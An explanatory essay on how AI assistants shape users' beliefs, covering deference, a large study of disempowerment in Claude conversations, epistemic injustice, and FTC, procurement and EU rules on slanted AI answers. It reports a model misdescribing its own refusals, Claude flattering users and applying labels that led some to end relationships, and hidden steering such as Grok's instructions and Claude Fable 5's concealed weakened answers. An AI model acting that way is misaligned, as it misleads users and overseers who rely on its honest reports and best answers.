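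Lange also says that AI systems, unlike human experts, show no hesitation and give no reasons. This is truer of programs that classify medical scans than of chatbots, which give reasons when asked. But those reasons may be unreliable. The Oversight Board found that one model misdescribed its own pattern of refusals.

In practice, Lange's rule is close to Zagzebski's. He would have people defer to a proven AI system by default, and withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

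- the question lies outside the area in which testers have validated the system
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider

He thinks few current systems have earned even this conditional deference, though some narrow tools for reading medical images come close.

Maya could follow Lange's rule perfectly and still be misled. She gets all her health news from the assistant, so she would probably not hear about its repeated errors or about an expert who disagreed with it. Her own reasons also came from the assistant, so her mistakes are not independent of its mistakes, and the 95 percent figure for agreement no longer applies. Weighing an adviser's word against one's own reasons helps only if some of those reasons came from another source.

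### What studies of reliance have found

*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) summarises research finding that heavy users of AI, especially younger ones, tend to think less critically, and that people often accept AI suggestions even when they are wrong. The link between heavy use and weak critical thinking doesn't show which causes the other. The summary also suggests that the tool's design matters, since AI that asks students to justify their views can strengthen their sense of responsibility for what they believe. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, similarly blame unstructured delegation, and point out that people have handed over mental work since the invention of writing.

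*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with an AI assistant. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two were academic researchers. The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might wrongly come to believe that the land is scrub, give in to pressure to rank jobs above nature, or submit an AI-written comment that doesn't express their view.

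A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. They also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written.

| Kind of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
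| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The researchers looked for signs of harm in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so the columns do not show successive stages of the same cases. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs about reality. The cause was usually that Claude agreed too readily with what users already thought, and seldom that it made things up.

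Among users who rated these conversations, approval was above average where there was moderate or severe potential for harm and where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where they had acted in ways they regretted. A person who doesn't know that a belief is false can't mark the conversation down for it, so the high ratings don't prove the claim of Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor that people want someone else to decide for them. Sharma and colleagues leave open that some people do want to defer.

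The rates are rough. Claude models classified the conversations and came within one severity level of human raters more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. The study covers only one company's product, and it can't show what users did next because it treats each conversation separately. Many people who regret following advice never return to say so, so the figures for actual harm are probably too low. Harm potential also rose over the year in a separate sample of rated conversations, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the choice of what to rate had changed.

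Maya would probably not appear in these figures. Her beliefs are accurate, and a classifier reading one of her conversations would find true statements and no sign of what the assistant had left out. But Sharma and colleagues also say that a doctor has the potential to disempower a patient, because the doctor controls both the treatment and the patient's understanding of it, and that description fits Maya's assistant well.

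Their definition also doesn't count losing a skill as disempowering unless people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge it or act on their values. Someone who uses satellite navigation can safely forget how to steer by the stars. But Maya would need to know how to judge an alarming headline if she ever stopped using the assistant or the company changed its rule.

### Who supplies the words

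People also need concepts to understand their own lives, and counting their true and false beliefs does not show which concepts they lack. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly harassed her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefit, she had no accepted term for what had happened. She gave "personal reasons" on the form, and officials rejected her claim. Women who met to compare such experiences then chose the term "sexual harassment".

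Wood knew the facts better than anyone, but lacked a shared way of interpreting them. Fricker calls this a hermeneutical injustice, in which people cannot make sense of an important part of their experience because their group has had too little say in forming society's shared concepts. It can happen even when nobody deliberately withholds a concept, as in Wood's case.

Suppose Maya tells her AI assistant that she is exhausted because her manager sends her work every night. The assistant treats this as a time management problem and gives her useful advice on planning her day. Everything it says is true. But if she had thought of the work as unpaid overtime, she might have seen her situation differently and asked whether her colleagues had the same complaint.

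AI could also reduce this kind of injustice. A woman in Wood's position today could describe what happened and learn the term "sexual harassment" within seconds. But language models learn from existing text, so they are less likely to suggest a term that a small group has only just begun to use. They can also apply labels too readily. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called users' partners "narcissistic" or "toxic", and users accepted the label and sometimes ended the relationship. Kitsik explains that labels can have this effect because concepts guide the conclusions people draw. For example, someone who accepts that her partner is a narcissist will probably also expect him not to change.

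The members of Wood's group found their term by talking to one another. If Maya and her colleagues each take the problem to a private assistant, they may all get helpful advice and never discover that they share it.

### Power that someone uses kindly

The objections so far have concerned what happens to Maya's beliefs and understanding. Political philosophers in the republican tradition object to her position even if neither is harmed. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave depends on his goodwill. Pettit calls this condition domination.

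The comparison with slavery is extreme, since Maya can delete the app. But the company can change its rule without telling her, much as an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions, and nobody can make the company explain why. A company's own rules about respecting users' autonomy don't solve this problem if the company can rewrite them at any time.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar uses related ideas to examine algorithmic intermediaries, his term for the computer systems through which people increasingly deal with one another, such as search engines and social media feeds. He argues that these systems govern the relationships that pass through them, and that good results are not enough to justify this power. Those who hold it must also use it through fair procedures and have the proper authority to hold it. Maya's accurate beliefs are a good result, but they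 don't show that the company has met either of these other requirements.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, critics of Pettit, hold that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. They would say Maya has lost very little if the company will almost certainly never misuse its power. A related worry is that Pettit's standard condemns too much, because every doctor and newspaper editor has some power over what others know. But domination comes in degrees, and it is greater where people have no alternative and no way to complain. Maya can ask another doctor for a second opinion, and doctors answer to professional bodies.

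The company could publish its rule, let Maya look up anything the assistant left out, and make it easy for her to consult a rival. If she is too busy to do any of this, she will read the same answers and end up with the same beliefs. Someone who cares only about accuracy will see no improvement, but Pettit's theory implies that she is now freer because she depends less on the company's goodwill. These options could even make her beliefs less accurate, if she one day looks up the headline about the doctor and draws the wrong conclusion. A defender of epistemic paternalism would have to count that against the options, while a republican could accept it in exchange for her not having a master.

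## Who decides what counts as a fair answer, and by what rules

Any rule against slanted answers gives part of a company's power over those answers to whoever decides which ones are slanted. A law could require the company behind Maya's health assistant to publish its rule for leaving out reports, and could fine it for unfair answers. But a regulator would then have to decide which answers were unfair, and could use that authority to favour its own views.

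*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that AI systems should have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as too likely to be false. Institutions would test systems before release and judge their statements afterwards. The paper warned that political interests might capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda.

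A ban on false statements would miss much of the problem, since even a chatbot told to use only accurate claims raised people's belief in conspiracy theories. Rules would also have to cover slant, which is harder to judge than falsehood because the judge must decide what a fair answer contains. Suppose nine in ten studies find that a medicine works, while the public is evenly split. An answer could give each side half the space, give the favourable studies nine tenths of it, or state that the medicine works. People could defend any of these as neutral, and a regulator who picked one would be deciding what millions of patients read.

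### What the FTC proposed

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that had acted against Lorillard's cigarette advertisements, proposed a policy on slanted AI systems. Its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices, to companies that market AI.

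ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) sets out the argument that an AI company deceives its customers if it deliberately makes its system give worse answers to serve some other aim, without telling anyone. The reasoning is that AI companies, through their marketing and by selling such a product at all, have led customers to believe that the system aims for the best answer it can give. Customers rely on this and mostly don't check the answers.

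According to the National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the FTC counts half-truths as deception if they mislead even a "significant minority" of consumers. A company whose system writes only true sentences could therefore still break the law by giving customers a false impression of how the system chose those sentences.

Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that the FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from honest errors and exempts hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits. A company may also steer its system openly if it discloses this prominently enough that users no longer expect the best possible answer; a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

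The theory fits some known cases well, such as the instruction for Grok to ignore certain critics of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, and the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5's answers. But it probably does not cover the favourable answers that models give about governments that control their own media, because no developer seems to have intended them.

The FTC took up this subject because of an executive order. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to limit state regulation of AI. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, explains that the order gave the FTC 90 days to describe when the ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The main target was Colorado, which had made AI companies potentially liable for discriminatory results. The FTC argues that a company might distort accurate answers to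 avoid this liability and then hide the change. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) added that federal law overrides a state law to the extent that they conflict.

Zweifel-Keegan, in *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, points out that Colorado's original duty was narrower than the draft suggests. It applied only where AI was a substantial factor in an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or medical care. Colorado replaced that law in May 2026, before the FTC published anything, but the new version still makes developers liable for some discriminatory outcomes. Moriarty thinks the draft barely argues for overriding state law, and that its lasting effect could be a fairly aggressive theory for regulating AI companies, even though the order that led to it was meant to reduce regulation.

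The policy is still a proposal. The FTC's two commissioners voted to ask for comments, the comment period closed on 31 July, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described the statement as proposed on 29 November. Even a final version would not be law. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding guidance an agency can give, so the FTC would still have to persuade a court that a particular company had deceived people.

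### Why the critics object

Groups that often disagree with one another opposed the draft. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), which campaign for free expression online, argue that developers have no unaltered model to return to. They say a model is of little practical use before post-training, which always involves human choices about which answers are better.

ZwillGen illustrates the problem by asking three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. Nobody could show that one list was the "best output". ZwillGen also asks what the FTC would make of a developer who trains a model not to flatter its users. This training makes the answers more accurate, but it overrides the wishes of the many users who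 enjoy flattery.

The argument about baselines is right, but it proves less than the critics want. Judge Parker could tell from the magazine article that Lorillard had misled people, without a theory of what a perfectly neutral cigarette advertisement would be. Where a similar record exists, such as an instruction to ignore certain sources, a court could judge the omission without deciding what an ideal answer would be.

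The constitutional objection is stronger. The First Amendment protects the editorial choices of private speakers, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the US Supreme Court said that the government may not correct the balance of what they publish. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers claim to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer. A later Commission with different politics could use the same power against what a model tells people about climate science or vaccines.

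The draft's examples add to this suspicion. One is a developer who trains a model to correct what they believe are "historical injustices" in the facts, and another is a company that puts "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy. The draft also mentions companies that give in to public pressure or follow their employees' political agendas, which could happen on either side. But Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), of the advocacy group Free Press, argue that the terms are vague enough for the FTC to pick its targets by their views. Companies might then change their models just to avoid an investigation, and no judge would examine the pressure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the FTC made a very similar argument in February 2026, when it warned Apple News about its selection of stories.

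Critics also dispute the claim that correcting for bias makes a model less accurate. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition systems, which worked well for white men but badly for many other people because developers had trained them mainly on white men's faces. Better training data made them more accurate overall. Corrections can also introduce errors, as Google's historically inaccurate pictures showed, so each one should be judged by whether it brought answers closer to the facts.

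Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, cite two examples from the FTC's past. In 2004 activists asked the agency to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". FTC chairman Timothy Muris declined because the agency could not assess the slogan without assessing the news. In a later case the FTC sued the seller of a book about reversing diabetes. A federal court refused to judge the book's medical theories but found two of the advertising claims misleading. One was that the method had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of the book was entirely about diet.

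That distinction suggests a narrower rule, which even these critics seem to accept. Szóka and colleagues agree that an AI system may be deceiving people if it recommends products because of a hidden financial interest. OpenAI has promised that advertising will not influence ChatGPT's answers, and a regulator could test that promise without deciding what is true about politics. ZwillGen wants the FTC to ask companies for evidence behind the specific claims they make. The narrower rule gives officials much less power, but it does not cover political slant unless a company has promised something measurable about it.

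Szóka and colleagues would leave political slant to the market, since people can put the same question to several assistants and compare the answers. They also criticise the draft's only evidence about consumers' expectations, an Anthropic finding that 8.7 percent of users check important facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. The FTC took this to mean that over 90 percent accept the answers unchecked and trust the system's aims. Szóka and colleagues reply that people may be busy or lazy. But busy or lazy people will not compare several assistants either, so the same figure weakens the case for their own remedy, unless many users check facts somewhere Anthropic cannot see.

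### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The American government has more freedom when it is the customer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) summarises a July 2025 order requiring agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model is truthful, puts accuracy and objectivity first and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it is a nonpartisan tool that does not favour ideological dogmas. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a line from the order saying that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, though the FTC showed much less hesitation in its draft a year later.

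The White House's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* is more flexible than its title suggests. It bans sellers from building partisan judgements into a model, except those the user asked for or can readily see. The White House also told its budget office to let sellers comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results. A company could therefore sell a model with a point of view if it was open about it. But the order also lists some ideas as ideological, including "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias", so an official using that list is unlikely to look equally hard for slant in the other direction.

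A December 2025 budget office memo requires agencies to include the principles in all new contracts for language models, according to Department of Energy guidance (2026). The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, has drafted a standard clause. The law firm Venable (2026) reports that the June version dropped an earlier reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. That version bars companies from intentionally adding partisan judgements through the choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieval or system prompts.

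That list covers access and interpretation well, and it includes most of the places where a developer can introduce a slant. But the word "intentionally" excludes bias that a model inherits from its training data, such as the influence of Chinese state newspapers on American models. A developer who removed some of those newspapers' text from the training data would be making a deliberate political choice, and might have to prove that accuracy was the reason.

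Under an earlier version of the clause, the government could test a model for bias at any time without revealing its methods, and could end the contract if the model failed, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Secret tests are harder to cheat, but they also make the government harder to supervise. A company that lost a contract could not tell whether its model was biased or an official had simply disliked its answers. It would be fairer to publish the scoring rules in advance and the questions after the test.

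Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that this order may well be lawful, since a government can generally choose what it buys. But the Brennan Center (2025), a legal research institute, predicts that the order will promote censorship and reduce access to information online. That could happen if companies find it cheaper to sell everyone the same model than to maintain a separate one for the government. How often companies do this is unclear, and it matters more to the public than the wording of the contracts.

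### European rules about process

European law mostly regulates how companies select information, so officials do not have to decide what a fair answer is. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms to explain the main criteria they use to rank content. The largest platforms and search engines must also offer a ranking not based on a profile of the user, assess the risks they pose to elections and public debate, and give approved researchers access to data.

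These duties address visibility. Complying with them takes staff and paperwork, and a company can weaken them by describing its criteria vaguely or hiding the alternative ranking in a menu. The choice may also come too late, since X users who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts it had led them to. Lawmakers wrote the act mainly with feeds and search pages in mind, so it applies less clearly to a chatbot that writes one answer.

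The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot built to talk people out of their savings, but it would hardly cover a slight preference for one political party spread over millions of answers. The act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A summary can show which kinds of source a developer used, but it would need much more detail to show how many web pages had copied a government's newspapers.

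Britain's competition authority has concentrated on access, proposing in January 2026 that Google should have to let publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews without disappearing from ordinary search results. This would give newspapers some bargaining power with a company they cannot do without. But readers may be worse off if more good publishers vanish from AI answers, as the BBC did from ChatGPT's, and state media and partisan sites take their place.

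### What companies promise about their own models

AI companies also write rules for their models. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Both cover selective truth as well as lying. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec forbid a model from steering users towards its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution treats selective emphasis and technically true but misleading statements as deception.

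The two companies also take similar positions on politics. OpenAI wants its models to describe the significant views on a disputed question in proportion to their support, without making fringe opinions look more credible than they are. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to find Claude fair, and by default it wants Claude to keep its opinions on the most divisive subjects to itself. Neither company asks its models to give all sides equal space on every question, and both expect plain answers where the evidence is clear. For now, the companies themselves decide which questions are open.

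In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves and to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude is to consider whether the process is fair, whether courts or voters can still check the result, and whether the people involved are acting openly. OpenAI's principles are briefer on power and independent thought, but they rule out using its models to undermine human autonomy or civic participation.

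Outsiders can read these rules and compare them with a model's answers. They can't inspect the training, confirm that every customer gets the same model, or stop a company from rewriting the rules. A rule for the model also doesn't bind the company. In its constitution, Anthropic told Claude not to give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending otherwise. Five months later, the company released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that had much the same effect. Because Anthropic had published the rule, critics could cite it against the company.

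### Ways for outsiders to check

Some remedies need no official to define a fair answer, because they help users and researchers judge for themselves.

| Remedy | Part of control it mainly addresses | Main cost | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing system prompts | Interpretation, plus any sources the prompt excludes | Rivals can copy the prompt and attackers can study it | Moving the instruction into post-training |
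| Audits in several languages | Interpretation | Skilled readers, needed again for each new model | Tuning the model on the auditor's questions |
| Showing sources, including rejected ones | Visibility | Longer and more cluttered answers | Filling the web with partisan pages |
| Competing assistants | All three, if the assistants are independent | Users' time and perhaps a second subscription | Selling one model under several names |

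Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think a law requiring companies to publish system prompts might survive a constitutional challenge, because companies would be releasing existing text rather than admitting to a bias or taking a side. They cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported some openness about these prompts. But publishing the prompts would not reveal anything built in during training, like Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, so it would expose careless owners more reliably than those determined to hide a bias.

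The same groups suggest that companies could publish model cards, short standard descriptions of a model. They are more doubtful about making companies publish scores on standard tests. Reviews of such tests have found that researchers often fail to define what they are measuring, rarely check whether differences could be due to chance, and reuse old questions that don't represent the subject. A "neutrality score" from a test with these flaws could mislead people more than no score would.

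Audits that change only the language or the country in a question avoid part of this difficulty, because the auditor can notice that two answers differ without knowing the ideal answer. However, they won't detect a model that is equally slanted in every language. A difference can also be justified, such as a warning about protesting that appears only for countries where protest is dangerous. The auditor still has to explain the difference, but other people can repeat the questions and dispute the explanation.

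A list of sources would be more useful if it included the pages the system found and rejected, so that a critic could ask why the answer left them out. Few users would open those pages, but a journalist or a rival company might, and could then warn everybody else, as Reader's Digest did about the cigarette advertisement. When answers are private, users must also be able to save and share them with the list attached.

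Forethought, the research organisation where Rose Hadshar works, has sketched tools that would do some of this checking automatically. One would attach notes to misleading material anywhere online, if people who usually disagree with each other found the notes helpful. Another would highlight sentences that are persuasive but misleading. Because these tools address interpretation, they could catch true statements used to mislead, which an ordinary fact-check would pass. But highlighting also depends on judgements about slant, and if most people used the same tool, its owner would be a new gatekeeper. Notes that need agreement between opponents are harder for any one group to control, but they would be missing on the questions that divide people most.

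### A short warning before the conversation

Warning people takes less effort than any of these measures. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before talking to a chatbot, participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present information selectively.

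The researchers ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of fifteen political questions. The chatbot argued against each participant's view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle. Without a warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 in the direction the chatbot argued for. Across both experiments, warnings reduced this movement by 48 percent, with an uncertainty range of about 37 to 60 percent.

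Some of that movement might have happened without any persuasion, since people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time. The comparison between warned and unwarned participants still holds, because the researchers assigned them at random. If anything, the warning would then have removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. That is useful because a company or regulator often won't know which way a system leans. The result for the second experiment alone is less certain, because the effect of the general warning narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and that of the more specific warning narrowly met it.

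In these experiments the chatbot was always trying to change people's minds, so it made sense to doubt it, but most real conversations are not like that. Suppose an honest conversation moves someone 8 points towards the truth, a slanted one moves them 8 points away, and a warning halves both effects. If one conversation in ten is slanted, people move an average of 6.4 points towards the truth without the warning (0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 8) and only 3.2 points with it. The warning would help on balance only if more than half of all conversations were slanted, or if it reduced the effect of slanted conversations more than that of honest ones.

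Orchinik and Rand have some evidence that the effect was not blanket distrust. Participants' trust in AI in general fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be chance. But people could trust AI in general and still be less willing to learn from a particular answer, and the researchers call for tests with accurate, helpful chatbots. They also note that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, than for political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. The experiments also did not test whether people still notice a warning after seeing it many times.

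A warning changes how people interpret an answer but doesn't supply the missing facts. Someone warned about the official's four favourable reports may trust them less, but still can't read the other six. Warnings are also easy to abuse. A government that could choose which assistants had to carry one could put it on those that criticised it and exempt its favourites. Requiring the same warning on every assistant would prevent that, but users couldn't tell from it which assistants deserve more suspicion.
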